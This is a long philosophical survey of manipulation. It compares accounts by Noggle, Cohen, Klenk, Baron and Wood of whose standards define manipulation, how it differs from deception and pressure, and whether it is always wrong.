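A fanatic is wrongly convinced that the refugees who have moved into his town carry a deadly disease. He describes the danger to his neighbors in horrible detail until they are as frightened as he is. A cynical lobbyist has a client who wants the town to close a bridge. The bridge is about to collapse, and the engineering argument the client gave him is sound, but the lobbyist thinks the bridge is safe and the argument is nonsense. He presents the argument to the council as if he believed it, and the council closes the bridge.

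| Whose standards count? | The fanatic | The cynic |
|---|---|---|
| The influencer's | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| The target's | Depends on which of the neighbors' opinions we use | Depends on which of the council's opinions we use |
| The objectively correct ones | Manipulation | Not manipulation |

Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards. His main argument is a comparison with lying. A person lies if he asserts what he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true, and someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. Likewise, the cynic acts manipulatively and the fanatic does not. Noggle also wants people to be able to tell when they are manipulating someone, because there is little point in forbidding what they cannot recognize in themselves. They can be sure of what they think another person ought to believe or feel, but they may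 not know what she thinks or what is really fitting.

Several other accounts lead to the same two verdicts. Mills requires the manipulator to know that the reasons he offers are bad. Gorin's honest persuader would stop if he found a flaw in his case. The fanatic might stop too, but the cynic keeps talking even though he believes he has found one. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that people in a democracy should not appeal to reasons they do not accept or to emotions they do not share, a test the fanatic passes because he feels the fear he appeals to.

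Judging influence by the target's own standards gives odd results, though it sounds respectful. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, separates general standards from their application to a particular situation. The fanatic's neighbors presumably think that people should fear only real dangers. Their fear is a mistake by that general standard, but it is also a mistake by the objective standard, so the choice between the two makes no difference here. If we go instead by their particular opinion before he spoke, which was that there was nothing to fear, then he led them away from it, but anyone who changes another person's mind does the same, including a doctor with proof of a real epidemic. If we go by what they think afterward, their fear is entirely justified. Werner adds a different problem. Some people feel that they deserve to be guilty about nearly everything,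 and an influencer who exploits this does not move them away from their own standards.

Hanna defends the objective version. It fits the intuition that something bad has happened to the fanatic's neighbors, and we can say so without knowing what the fanatic was thinking. But it implies that two people who reflect carefully together and sincerely agree on how one of them should feel were engaged in manipulation if they were both wrong, which Werner finds hard to believe. Its verdict on the cynic is also uncomfortable, since he was trying to deceive the council and doesn't count as manipulative only because he misjudged the bridge.

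Werner's main target is Noggle's account, on which influence is manipulative only if it moves someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer considers ideal for that person. Werner imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student from an oppressed group with elaborate condescension, intending to make her fearful and unsure of herself. The principal sincerely thinks she ought to feel this way, because it reminds her of her place, so on Noggle's account he is probably not manipulating her. Werner also invents Egon, who is certain that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal whenever they serve him. Egon constantly lies, flatters and plays on people's feelings, but he never manipulates anyone on Noggle's account, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal for them. The account thus makes it harder to count people as manipulative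 the more self-centered they are, when we would expect the reverse.

Noggle accepts some of this. He says that children who sulk because they honestly think their wishes matter more than other people's are not being manipulative, and that a sincere racist may be worse than someone who stirs up racial fears without sharing them. Manipulation is one vice among several, and we can condemn the principal without using that word. This is a fair reply about the fanatic, but it is much weaker for Egon, whom almost anyone would call a manipulator before anything else.

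Werner also argues that Noggle's account counts some people as manipulators who are not. One day the principal, out of professional habit, is helpful and encouraging to the student. He still thinks it would be better for her to stay ignorant, so by his own standards he is leading her astray. Surely he is not manipulating her, but Noggle probably doesn't have to say that he is. On Noggle's definition, a manipulator *tries* to make someone fall short of the manipulator's own standards. The principal only knows that he is doing something he regards as harmful to her, so the objection works only if foreseeing an effect is the same as aiming at it.

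A more serious worry concerns people who want to avoid manipulating others, whom Noggle advises to look into their own hearts. Suppose a woman wonders whether she is making her brother feel guiltier than he should. She could ask how guilty *she* would think it right to feel in his place, but that ignores how he differs from her. Or she could ask what she would think if she had all his values and commitments, but then she is really applying his standards. Noggle does not tell her which to do. Werner compares the problem to a book that calls itself a biography of David Hume although every event in it comes from the life of Aretha Franklin. At some point, the title is not enough to make the book about Hume. Egon's idea of what is "ideal for you" is likewise about you only in name, and we cannot say so without making some judgment about what would actually be good for you.

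One response is to count both kinds of standard, but who qualifies as a manipulator then depends on how we combine them. If manipulation requires both bad intentions and an actually bad result, neither the fanatic nor the cynic is a manipulator, whereas both are if either condition is enough. The early version of Barnhill's definition combines the manipulator's own ideals with the target's actual interests, while in the published version she leaves open whose ideals count. She suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent about this.

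She may well be right, because we use the word in two ways. When we use it to accuse an influencer, his own beliefs seem to matter most. When we use it to describe what happened to the target, it matters more whether her fear was out of place. Noggle later suggested a similar division. We would use the influencer's standards to judge whether he was guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective standards to decide questions of policy, such as whether doctors should use nudges. Werner objects that this splits the concept in two, but we already separate whether a statement is false from whether the speaker lied, without confusion. Egon remains a problem for judging guilt by the influencer's standards, and solving it probably means also requiring influencers to take the other person's point of view seriously to some minimum degree.

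### Where deception fits

The cynic may be like a liar, but some manipulation seems to involve no deception, as when a rival openly tempts a recovering alcoholic. Such cases count against the political theorist Robert Goodin, who came close to equating manipulation with deception in 1980. He proposed to test for manipulation by asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's presumed will. People who otherwise agree are also divided over whether all deception is manipulation. Noggle counts lying as one form of manipulation, but Barnhill says that simply lying to someone is not manipulation, and excludes it with a special clause that she admits readers may find ad hoc.

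Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, distinguishes deception from manipulation by how a false belief comes about. When we deceive people, we give them false information and their judgment works normally, whereas when we manipulate them into a false belief, we interfere with how they judge information that may be accurate. For example, a pharmaceutical company makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which contain the same drug. The company has caused a false belief on purpose, but pills have to be some color, and the color isn't false information. In another example, one shop posts a sign saying that it charges customers 3% extra for paying by credit card, and the shop next door describes the same price difference as a discount for cash. Most people conclude that the second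 shop is cheaper, although both signs are accurate.

Cohen holds that deception does not require words. In an example from Kant, a man packs a suitcase where others can see him so that they will think he is about to leave on a journey. Cohen counts this as deception because observers know what packing a suitcase normally means. The pills have no such meaning. Iago deceives Othello by insinuating things that are untrue, and also makes him so jealous that he can no longer weigh evidence properly.

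Cohen's line between deception and manipulation produces at least one strange result. Suppose a man tells a woman something so implausible that she does not believe it. She then decides that he would hardly risk telling such a story unless it were true, and so she comes to believe it, as he had planned. Cohen says that the man manipulated her without deceiving her, because the falsehood did not convince her directly. Most people would call it deception. The distinction between bad input and bad processing is still useful, particularly for advertising, where a company can truthfully say that it has told no lies. It also matters morally to Cohen, who thinks that deception is pro tanto wrong and manipulation is not.

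His distinction depends partly on convention, however. He says literally true words can deceive if competent listeners would normally take them to imply something false. Gorin's researcher said that the new drug extends life for "twice as long". The researcher deceived patients if they would normally understand this to mean a substantial gain; otherwise, he only exploited their tendency to seize on good news. Whether he deceived them therefore depends on how people in that setting usually speak to each other.

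### How much guilt is fitting?

If convention can help decide what a sentence implies, it may also help decide what a person ought to feel. This would complicate the contrast between standards of reasoning and social norms, at least for emotions. Barnhill points out that people often disagree about whether a sad film is manipulative. She thinks their real disagreement is about how sad viewers should be, and it is not obvious what could settle that question.

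The father in California who presses his grown daughter to visit raises the same difficulty with more at stake. If she owes him a visit and has been putting it off, some guilt is fitting and he is only pointing that out. If she doesn't owe him a visit, he is trying to make her feel guilt she has no reason to feel. So to decide whether his plea is manipulative, we have to know how guilty a grown child should feel for staying away. Similarly, we cannot say whether a doctor exploits a patient's deference without some idea of how much deference is appropriate. That depends partly on evidence, since experienced doctors are more likely to be right, but it also seems to depend partly on respect.

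One answer is that the standard is the same everywhere and only the facts differ. The standard is that guilt should match the wrong a person has done. What children owe their parents may still depend on what families around them promise and rely on, just as Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant depends on an agreement. On this view, anyone who learned enough about the family, even an outsider, could work out how much guilt is fitting and would get the same answer.

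But two people could agree on all of that, including how serious it is to miss a visit, and still disagree about how guilty the daughter should feel. One might think a twinge is enough, while the other expects her to lose sleep. Their disagreement does not show that there is no correct amount, but nobody has a method for finding one. If there is none, the standard may come from the people one grew up among and may differ between cultures. This uncertainty is one reason Noggle relies on what the influencer believes. That does not remove the difficulty, because the father also learned somewhere how guilty a child should feel.

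## Manipulation as pressure or as carelessness about reasons

A teenager who nags for a phone doesn't need to trick anyone, since the nagging really will stop once the phone arrives. Klenk adds two similar cases. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he has made. Taylor, who hates drinking, has found a cheap room in an expensive city, but it is in a fraternity house where everyone drinks, and he feels he must join in to keep it. If Mark means what he says, nobody has misled Carola or Taylor. They give in to avoid the consequences of refusing.

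### Pressure short of coercion

Several philosophers have therefore described manipulation, or at least one kind of it, as pressure too weak to count as coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King give the example of a physician who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient does not take a drug he needs. He is not convinced that taking it is best, but she intimidates him, and he agrees because he wants a better relationship with her. He could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, though they say it would be "awkward and difficult" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Joel Feinberg placed manipulation below coercion on a "spectrum of force" that runs from outright compulsion down to simple requests. He thought that somewhere around manipulation or persuasion, we stop forcing people to act and merely get them to act.

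Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) argue that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly wants to convince the other person in good faith and instead puts calculated pressure on "the manipulable features" of her motivation. They call it coercion when the incentives are so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist. This is more precise than a spectrum, although "manipulable" is close to the word they are trying to explain.

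Most of these writers claim only that non-coercive pressure is enough to make influence manipulative, not that all manipulation is pressure. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello with hardly any. But if pressure is enough, ordinary incentives are manipulative too. The professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture puts pressure on her students, who miss out on the credit if they skip it, and she does not try to convince them that the lecture is worth hearing. An employer who pays double on Sundays puts similar pressure on her staff. We cannot separate these cases from manipulation by the strength of the pressure, because double pay may be much harder to resist than a teenager's sulking.

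Perhaps incentives improve a person's options and pressure makes them worse. That would clear the professor and the employer. But a woman who tells her partner that she will leave unless he stops gambling makes one of his options worse, and she may only be telling him what she will and won't accept. It is also unclear what to compare the options with. The physician is threatening to take something away if patients can count on their doctors to stay friendly whatever they decide, but she is offering a reward if patients normally have to earn a doctor's approval. So we would need to know what doctors and patients may expect of each other, which is close to Patricia Greenspan's idea that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship.

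### Deception, or playing on a weakness

Joel Rudinow faced this problem in 1978, in one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation. He began with the idea that people manipulate by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and "playing upon a supposed weakness". It fits the colleague who drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic and the teenager who counts on a parent's patience running out. It does not fit the professor, who doesn't need her students to have any weakness, since sensible students want good grades.

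Carola's case fits less well. Mark exploits her concern for him, and caring whether your husband hurts himself is not a weakness. If "weakness" covered anything about a person that someone else can exploit, a student's wish for good grades would be a weakness too.

Rudinow's best-known example, retold in *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021), raises a different difficulty. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later the police bring him back and recommend a night's observation, and the officer admits him. Smith deceived the police, but he told the officer exactly what he was going to do, and it worked because he changed the situation so that the officer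 had no real choice.

Noggle calls this situational manipulation and compares it to the "wrecking amendment", which legislators attach to a bill so that its own supporters will vote it down. He leaves open whether situational manipulation is the same thing as manipulating someone's mind. The officer's only "weakness" seems to be that he follows the clinic's rules.

Even if Rudinow's definition sorted every case correctly, many philosophers would be dissatisfied with it because it counts both deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses as manipulation without explaining why one word covers both. This complaint is reasonable but not decisive. Jade turned out to be two different minerals that shared a name because they look alike, and manipulation may also turn out to be two different things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle accepts this possibility but thinks we should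 draw that conclusion only after a serious search for something the two have in common.

Greenspan suggests that manipulation combines elements of coercion and deception, with "a foot in both". Many manipulators do use both, as when teenagers press a friend to smoke and exaggerate how much everyone will despise her if she refuses. But they could press her without exaggerating, and a manipulator can misdirect someone without pressing. Felicia Ackerman (1995) lists features that we associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, and argues that none is necessary or sufficient. Cohen's theory is similar, except that he thinks a metaphor unites the cases, because we speak of manipulation when one person seems to operate another like a mechanism.

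### Giving in as a mistake

Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that trickery and pressure do share a common factor, which is that both manipulate someone by getting them to make a mistake. He develops the idea in a 2025 book. With trickery, the mistake is a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt. With pressure, the mistake is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgment about what is best to do. Pressure counts as manipulation only if it works *because* the target is weak-willed in this way.

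This account handles incentives better than Rudinow's definition does. If a worker decides that double pay makes it worth coming in on Sunday, she is acting on her judgment. But a parent worn down by nagging may buy a child a phone while still thinking the child should have waited another year. Michael Cholbi suggests this could happen through what psychologists call ego depletion, the idea that resisting temptation uses up self-control, so that people eventually form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

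But the parent might also calculate that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. She then gives in without any weakness of will, so on Noggle's account the nagging has not manipulated her, even though the nagging is the same. Noggle could say that the teenager *tried* to manipulate her if the teenager hoped she would give in from weakness of will rather than calculation, but few teenagers have a view about which it will be.

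Carola is a harder case for him. Eating a bad lunch is much better than letting her husband hurt himself, so refusing would probably be a mistake. Noggle might call Mark's threat coercion, since it leaves her no reasonable alternative. But Mark might instead threaten only to sulk all evening. If Carola eats the lunch because she thinks the sulking would be worse, she may well be right, and she is acting on her own judgment. Yet such a threat is the standard example of emotional blackmail.

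The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing, and refers readers to Cohen's doubts. Cohen also disputes the broader idea that manipulation always leads people astray. In one of his cases, a beggar follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, and only then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, but he prefers to give to organizations and would not have stopped in the street. In the shop, his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and he would be embarrassed to eat the chocolates in front of a poor man, so he gives. According to Cohen, the beggar has manipulated him, but the father has acted on his own values and made no mistake.

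One could reply that the beggar only picked a good moment, as charities do when they send appeals before Christmas. Cohen's other case is stronger. Gabby does not mind whether she gets option A or option D, but Daphne badly wants her to choose D. Daphne first gives her good reasons to choose B. Once Gabby is used to B, Daphne talks her into C, and then into D. Each step is reasonable, and Gabby was content with D from the start. But she has no idea that Daphne planned the sequence, and she would probably feel used if she found out. Noggle might say that Gabby was wrong about what Daphne was doing. That seems doubtful if Gabby never thought about it, and her ignorance of the plan is not what makes D look attractive to her.

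### Looking at the influencer instead

Gabby's complaint would be about how Daphne treated her, which suggests looking in the influencer for what cases of manipulation have in common. Marcia Baron (2003) describes manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, a way of going too far where a virtuous person gets things right. The virtue concerns how far, how, when and for what ends to influence other people. Someone can also fall short of it, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home without trying to stop him. On this view, Iago and the nagging teenager do not need to use similar methods, because what they share is going wrong about how to influence other people.

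As a definition, this is too broad. A robber also goes too far in influencing others. So does someone who keeps offering a friend sound arguments about a decision that is hers to make, after she has asked him to stop, but he is a nuisance rather than a manipulator. Baron also says, in a remark Cohen quotes, that manipulative people either do not regard others as rational at all or feel "an impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them as rational". This helps with the persistent arguer, who has no such impatience. The robber presumably does, so we still need something to distinguish him from a manipulator.

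Klenk proposes a more specific failing. On Klenk's definition, a person acts manipulatively if and only if he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do so. A method reveals reasons if it helps a person see her reasons and respond to them, which a picture or a display of emotion can do as well as an argument. To apply the definition, we can ask whether the influencer would still have used his method if it had revealed no reasons. A manipulator would have, as long as it worked, while someone who wanted to persuade would have looked for another method.

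Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Iago does not care whether Othello has good reason to do what Iago wants, even though Iago plans very carefully. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, uses "indifference" instead of "carelessness" because the earlier term made readers think of lazy people.

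Klenk's view depends on why someone chose a method, which is not the same as whether he means well.

| Influencer | Wants what is good for the target? | Chose the method to reveal reasons? | Manipulative on Klenk's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent who gets a small child dressed by making it a race | Yes | No | Yes |
| A marketer whose poster gives a medicine's real benefits | Not particularly | Yes | No |
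| A politician who uses good arguments only because they win votes | No | No | Yes |

The example of the parent comes from Cohen, who imagines telling a daughter that she is "truly a grown up" if she can dress faster than you. Klenk agrees that parents often manipulate young children, who cannot yet follow many reasons. Parents may dislike the word, but his definition is neutral, and he thinks such manipulation becomes less acceptable as children grow older. His definition also covers a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level, because the manager does not choose the display to show students why salad is good for them, even though he may care a great deal about their health.

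The marketer's case is less simple than the table suggests. Klenk says that she need not care about the goals of everyone who walks past, which is surely right, since otherwise nearly all selling would be manipulative. But suppose she chose an accurate poster only because tests showed that it sold more medicine than a misleading one. Then she is as indifferent to people's reasons as the politician, and on Klenk's view she acts manipulatively. Two marketers could therefore put up identical posters while only one of them manipulated the public. People who read the posters could not tell which one, and they might reasonably think the difference didn't matter to them.

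The politician's voters have more to complain about. They care about the environment and she gives them sound arguments for protecting it, but she does not care about it herself. They will probably assume that she does, so there may be some trickery here as well. A case from Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) avoids the trickery. The paper attacks the common view that manipulators always bypass or subvert the target's reason. In the case, which Cohen quotes, Jacques believes that life without God is not worth living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself.

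If James would have used bad arguments had they worked better, he is a manipulator under Klenk's definition. But suppose James would never use an argument he thought unsound. Then he does seem to choose his method partly because it reveals reasons, and it is doubtful that the definition covers him, even though he still wants his cousin dead. Klenk might accept this, since he thinks that someone who cares about the process and not about the outcome does not seem manipulative, and we have harsher words than "manipulative" for James anyway.

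More awkwardly, the definition includes a lot. The applicant who wears a suit because suits get people hired has chosen it for its effect. In one of Cohen's examples, a man in a bad mood also chooses his words for their effect when he tells a stranger asking for directions that he has "no clue", to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks this is a plain lie and not manipulation, because the man does not need to understand anything about how the stranger's mind works. Both Klenk's account and Noggle's seem to count it as manipulation.

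Incentives are a problem for Klenk's account too. The professor offers extra credit because it fills the lecture hall, and if free pizza had worked better, she might have offered that. Her offer does show the students a reason to come, but she has just created that reason, and Mark's threat shows Carola a reason in the same way. Klenk could say that both of them manipulate and that only Mark does anything objectionable, but then something other than indifference has to explain why we object to Mark. Klenk himself says that the account of what it takes to reveal reasons needs more work.

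### How much must a manipulator intend?

On Noggle's 1996 definition, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of a standard. Klenk objects that manipulators rarely want this. The cafeteria manager wants students to eat salad and would be just as pleased if they chose it after careful thought. Similarly, a fraudster wants the money, and hardly anyone deceives people for its own sake. This objection works better for the manager than for the fraudster, because people can intend a means without valuing it in itself, and the fraudster plans his deception in detail.

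Baron (2014) sets a weaker condition for manipulation than Noggle does. She thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and to show "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". A man who is determined to get a friend to lend him money, and who says whatever comes into his head until she agrees, fits this description even if he never set out to mislead her or wear her down. Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their aim.

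Kate Manne (2014) goes further with the example of Joan, who gives very expensive presents to some of her relatives because she feels they neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this and might be hurt by the suggestion. Manne thinks Joan is being manipulative, and that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

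Anyone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. But there might be evidence of her aim besides what she says about herself. If the gifts become more lavish whenever a relative fails to call, and stop once he starts visiting, it is hard to believe that she is only being generous. Still, relatives who resent her could interpret almost any present this way, and Joan could not refute them by honestly reporting what she had in mind. Noggle wanted manipulators to be able to recognize what they are doing, and Joan might need a frank friend to point it out to her.

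Klenk can include Joan fairly easily, because he does not require manipulators to be conscious of their indifference. He thinks many people sulk, charm and pressure others because they are consumed by a need to get what they want. His 2024 version requires only that the influence is not an accident, which matters for whether software can manipulate.

Requiring a complicated intention also gives strange results for people who manipulate out of habit. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, writes that for some patients with personality disorders, manipulation is "an integral part of their interpersonal style". It would be odd to say that these patients aren't manipulating anyone because they don't plan it. It would be just as odd to say this of a three-year-old who cries because she has learned that it gets her carried. She is probably too young to have any idea of what her father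 ought to believe or feel, so she cannot be trying to lead him astray in Noggle's sense. Her father may still say that she is manipulating him, and he can say so without blaming her.

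## Whether manipulation is wrong by definition, usually wrong or neutral

A father can say that his three-year-old is manipulating him without blaming her. He may think that manipulation is wrong but that she is too young to know better, as he might if she told a lie. Or he may think that she has done nothing wrong, and that "manipulation" is just the name for one way of getting people to do things. Philosophers have defended nearly every position between this neutral view and the view that manipulation is always wrong.

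### From "always wrong" to "just influence"

On the strictest position, manipulation is wrong by definition. The word might mean, for example, wrongful influence other than coercion. But a definition can also include a milder judgment. Jongepier and Klenk point out that the word could imply that an act is bad in some respect without implying that it is wrong overall.

One could also argue on moral grounds that manipulation is always wrong. The strictest version, like Kant's view of lying, is that it is wrong whatever the consequences. On this view, the FBI interrogator should not have tricked the terrorist, even to stop the bomb. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds this as unappealing as Kant's view. A more moderate version is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning that its wrongness can be outweighed. The interrogator then does the right thing, but he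 should have used honest means if they would have worked just as well.

If manipulation is only presumptively wrong, there may be circumstances in which nothing counts against it. For example, actors play on an audience's feelings and athletes fake a move to mislead an opponent, and neither does anything wrong. Marcia Baron (2014) defends a view along these lines, combined with the pro tanto view. On this combined view, some circumstances cancel the presumption against manipulation. Otherwise, manipulation is wrong to some degree, though the need to prevent a great harm may outweigh this.

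Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong, writing that it is "not even typically bad". According to the summary of his book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, he also allows that manipulation is often morally bad. Both can be true, just as car accidents happen often although a typical journey ends safely.

The evolutionary psychologist David M. Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" neutrally, more or less as a synonym for "influence". In that sense, Rick the charity worker manipulates Valerie when he gives her reasons to donate. This usage may suit a scientist comparing all the ways people affect each other's behavior, but it removes the distinction people have in mind when they complain of manipulation.

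Two further cases help to separate these positions. In Noggle's case, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. The other case involves everyday influence of the kind Cohen calls a "social lubricant". Suppose a host sees that a guest is nervous and steers the conversation to the one subject the guest knows well, to help him relax.

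| Position | The interrogator's trick | The host and her guest | Keeping Tonya from her abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by definition | Not manipulation, if it was justified | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, if it was justified |
| Wrong without exception | Wrong | Wrong, if it is manipulation | Wrong |
| Always pro tanto wrong | Justified, but honest means would be better | Slightly wrong, if it is manipulation | Justified, but honest means would be better |
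| Presumptively wrong | Possibly nothing wrong with it | Nothing wrong with it | Justified, but something may still count against it |
| Not even typically bad | Depends on the details | Manipulation, and harmless | Depends on the details |
| Wholly neutral | The word settles nothing | The word settles nothing | The word settles nothing |

The view that manipulation is wrong by definition has an odd consequence. If the interrogator's trick was justified, he did not manipulate the terrorist. But if he used the same trick on a woman to get her savings, he would be manipulating her. Most people would say that he did the same thing in both cases and had a better reason for tricking the terrorist.

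### Wood's argument against condemning definitions

Allen Wood, who compared condemning definitions to the definition of murder, thinks that they are bad for moral argument. Spelled out step by step, his reasoning in a 2014 essay is roughly this:

1. A moral argument should do more than express our feelings for or against something. It should identify facts about the situation that give us good reasons to condemn or approve.
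2. A word can help with this only if we can tell whether it applies before we have decided whether the act is wrong.
3. If "manipulation" means wrongful influence, we cannot tell whether it applies until we have decided that.
4. So calling an act manipulation, in this sense, gives nobody a reason to condemn it. It assumes the conclusion that the argument was meant to support.

Suppose Tonya's sister says that Irving manipulated Tonya by making her feel guilty, and he denies it. If they use a condemning definition, they may seem to disagree about what he did when they really disagree about whether it was acceptable. If they use a neutral one, they could agree that he manipulated her and then discuss whether he should have.

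Wood had already treated a related word in this way. *Exploitation* (Wood 1995) defines exploiting a person as making use of her or her abilities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. This definition does not include wrongness. We regard exploitation as typically wrong because we think it shameful to treat someone like that and degrading to be treated that way.

His argument about "manipulation" is advice on how to use the word. He says that we would "generally do much better" with a neutral sense, but someone could follow that advice and still believe that the word implies wrongdoing in ordinary English. We would need evidence about how people use the word to show that it doesn't.

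In one of Wood's examples, which Jongepier and Klenk retell, a heckler interrupts a politician at a rally. The politician could call security, but instead silences him by skillful manipulation, and we might well applaud. This is a good counterexample to any definition on which manipulation must be wrong overall. But we applaud partly because nobody dragged the heckler out. We could still think it would have been better to answer him, so the example leaves open whether "manipulation" implies a pro tanto wrong.

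Wood also appeals to how people use the word in explanations. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it can be manipulative" is an informative answer. On a condemning definition it would be less informative, because it would partly repeat that something is wrong. This argument seems weaker, because a condemning word can explain what is wrong as long as it also describes. "Murder" is the standard example of a condemning word, but "he murdered his business partner" is still an informative answer to the question of what someone did wrong, because it tells us what kind of wrong he committed.

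### What people mean when they use the word

The usual reply to Wood is that a neutral definition leaves out part of what speakers mean. People who call an influence manipulation are typically criticizing it, and Noggle thinks a definition should preserve this if we want it to pick out disreputable kinds of influence. He adds that even with a neutral definition, we would still have to say which manipulation is wrong and why. Wood could happily agree with this second point, since he wanted people to argue about the facts that make an act wrong.

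It is harder to say whether the criticism is part of the word's meaning, because a word can suggest criticism that the speaker can then withdraw. "The nurse manipulated him into taking his heart medicine, and she was quite right to" may surprise a listener, but it makes sense. "She murdered him, and she was quite right to" sounds like a contradiction or a joke. So "manipulation" probably doesn't mean wrongful influence. It might still imply that there was some reason against the act, since the nurse could have had such a reason and still been right to do it. To test that, we would have to ask whether it makes sense to add that there was nothing at all to be said against what she did, and speakers may well disagree about that.

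To test whether moral judgment affects how people use the word "manipulation", researchers could describe the same tactic to two groups, with a good aim in one version and a bad aim in the other, and ask whether the influencer manipulated anyone. If it does, more people should say yes when the aim is bad. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, but the philosopher Joshua Knobe did something similar for "intentionally" in 2003. He told people about a company chairman who starts a program purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the effect was harmful, most people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When it was beneficial, most said that he did not help it intentionally, although he cared equally little about the environment in both versions.

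A similar result for "manipulation" would not settle the matter. People might avoid the word for a well-meaning influencer because they don't want to sound critical, even if they think it is strictly true of him. Jongepier and Klenk also doubt how much we can infer from surveys of laypeople, particularly if manipulation is a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. Their worry is reasonable for theories of manipulation, but less relevant to what ordinary speakers mean by the word.

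Jongepier and Klenk mention a more relaxed approach. We could accept that manipulation is not always bad, strictly speaking, but still call it bad in general because it is bad most of the time.

### Is manipulation bad most of the time?

Cohen would dispute even that. His book begins with an ordinary morning in which you set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed, text a touchy colleague a slightly dramatic account of why you are late in case she feels disrespected, and give your grouchy landlord a big smile on the stairs. Cohen counts all of this as manipulation. He remarks that perhaps no other behavior is so morally suspect and yet so universal.

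Cohen thinks manipulation seems bad only because the most extreme examples are bad. This is plausible up to a point, since philosophers who write about manipulation think of Iago sooner than of the landlord, and people rarely complain about pleasant, harmless influence. But it may also be that nobody calls the smile manipulation because it isn't manipulation. In that case Cohen has widened the concept, which would explain why it includes more harmless behavior. He and Baron could agree about whether each act in that morning was right or wrong and still disagree about whether manipulation is typically bad, because they would be counting different acts as manipulation.

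In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen also gives arguments that do not depend on counting. He looks for a feature that could make all manipulation pro tanto wrong, considers deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, and argues that none of them is present in every case. This is easy to accept if one shares his view that instances of manipulation resemble one another without having any feature in common. Philosophers who believe there is a common feature, such as indifference to the target's reasons, will want to know why that feature does not make manipulation pro tanto wrong.

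Cohen then argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto bad, because a good human life depends on it. Manipulation helps people to cooperate, get past psychological barriers and understand each other where argument would be useless or make things worse. He calls this part of his position "metaethical humanism", the view that we cannot tell what is good or bad without understanding what human beings are like. We might not need manipulation if people were never insecure or easily offended.

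But white lies are useful in much the same way, and Cohen thinks that deception *is* pro tanto wrong. If a kind lie about a haircut is slightly wrong despite being useful, usefulness isn't enough to show that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong. Cohen needs the stronger claim that manipulation is part of what makes human relationships good. This claim is quite convincing for the host who puts her guest at ease, because her attention to his feelings is a form of kindness. It is less convincing for the text message, which is exaggerated.

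### The terrorist and the friend

Tonya's case is more difficult for Cohen. Noggle finds it plausible that Irving does nothing wrong on balance when he manipulates her into staying away from her abusive partner, and also that it would have been better to help her some other way. If so, something counts against the manipulation even though it benefits her and supports her own decision. She has only just left her partner, so she might have particular reason to resent a friend who manipulates her, even if he means well.

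Sophie Gibert (2023) imagines a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. She thinks this is not even partly wrong, since the negotiator owes the man no apology afterward. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the police do not owe him an apology for locking him up either. Locking people up is normally a gross violation of their rights, but the hostage taker has plausibly forfeited his right to go free. He may likewise have forfeited his claim not to be manipulated.

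Parmer's reply supports a presumption against manipulation, but not the view that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, because if the hostage taker has forfeited his claim, nothing remains to be outweighed. The terrorist may have forfeited hers too, but a woman who leaves an abusive partner has forfeited nothing. Baron's position fits both verdicts, which is a good reason to prefer it. Someone who thinks manipulation is always pro tanto wrong could answer that there is still an objection to tricking a terrorist, but the threat of a bomb makes it hard to notice. We would then have to ask whether the interrogator should have preferred an honest method that worked equally fast, and people may not agree about that.

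### Harm and lost autonomy

If manipulation is not wrong by definition, something else must explain why it is wrong when it is. Noggle raised this problem in 1996. Deception may explain what is wrong with deceptive manipulation, but we still need an explanation for the other kinds.

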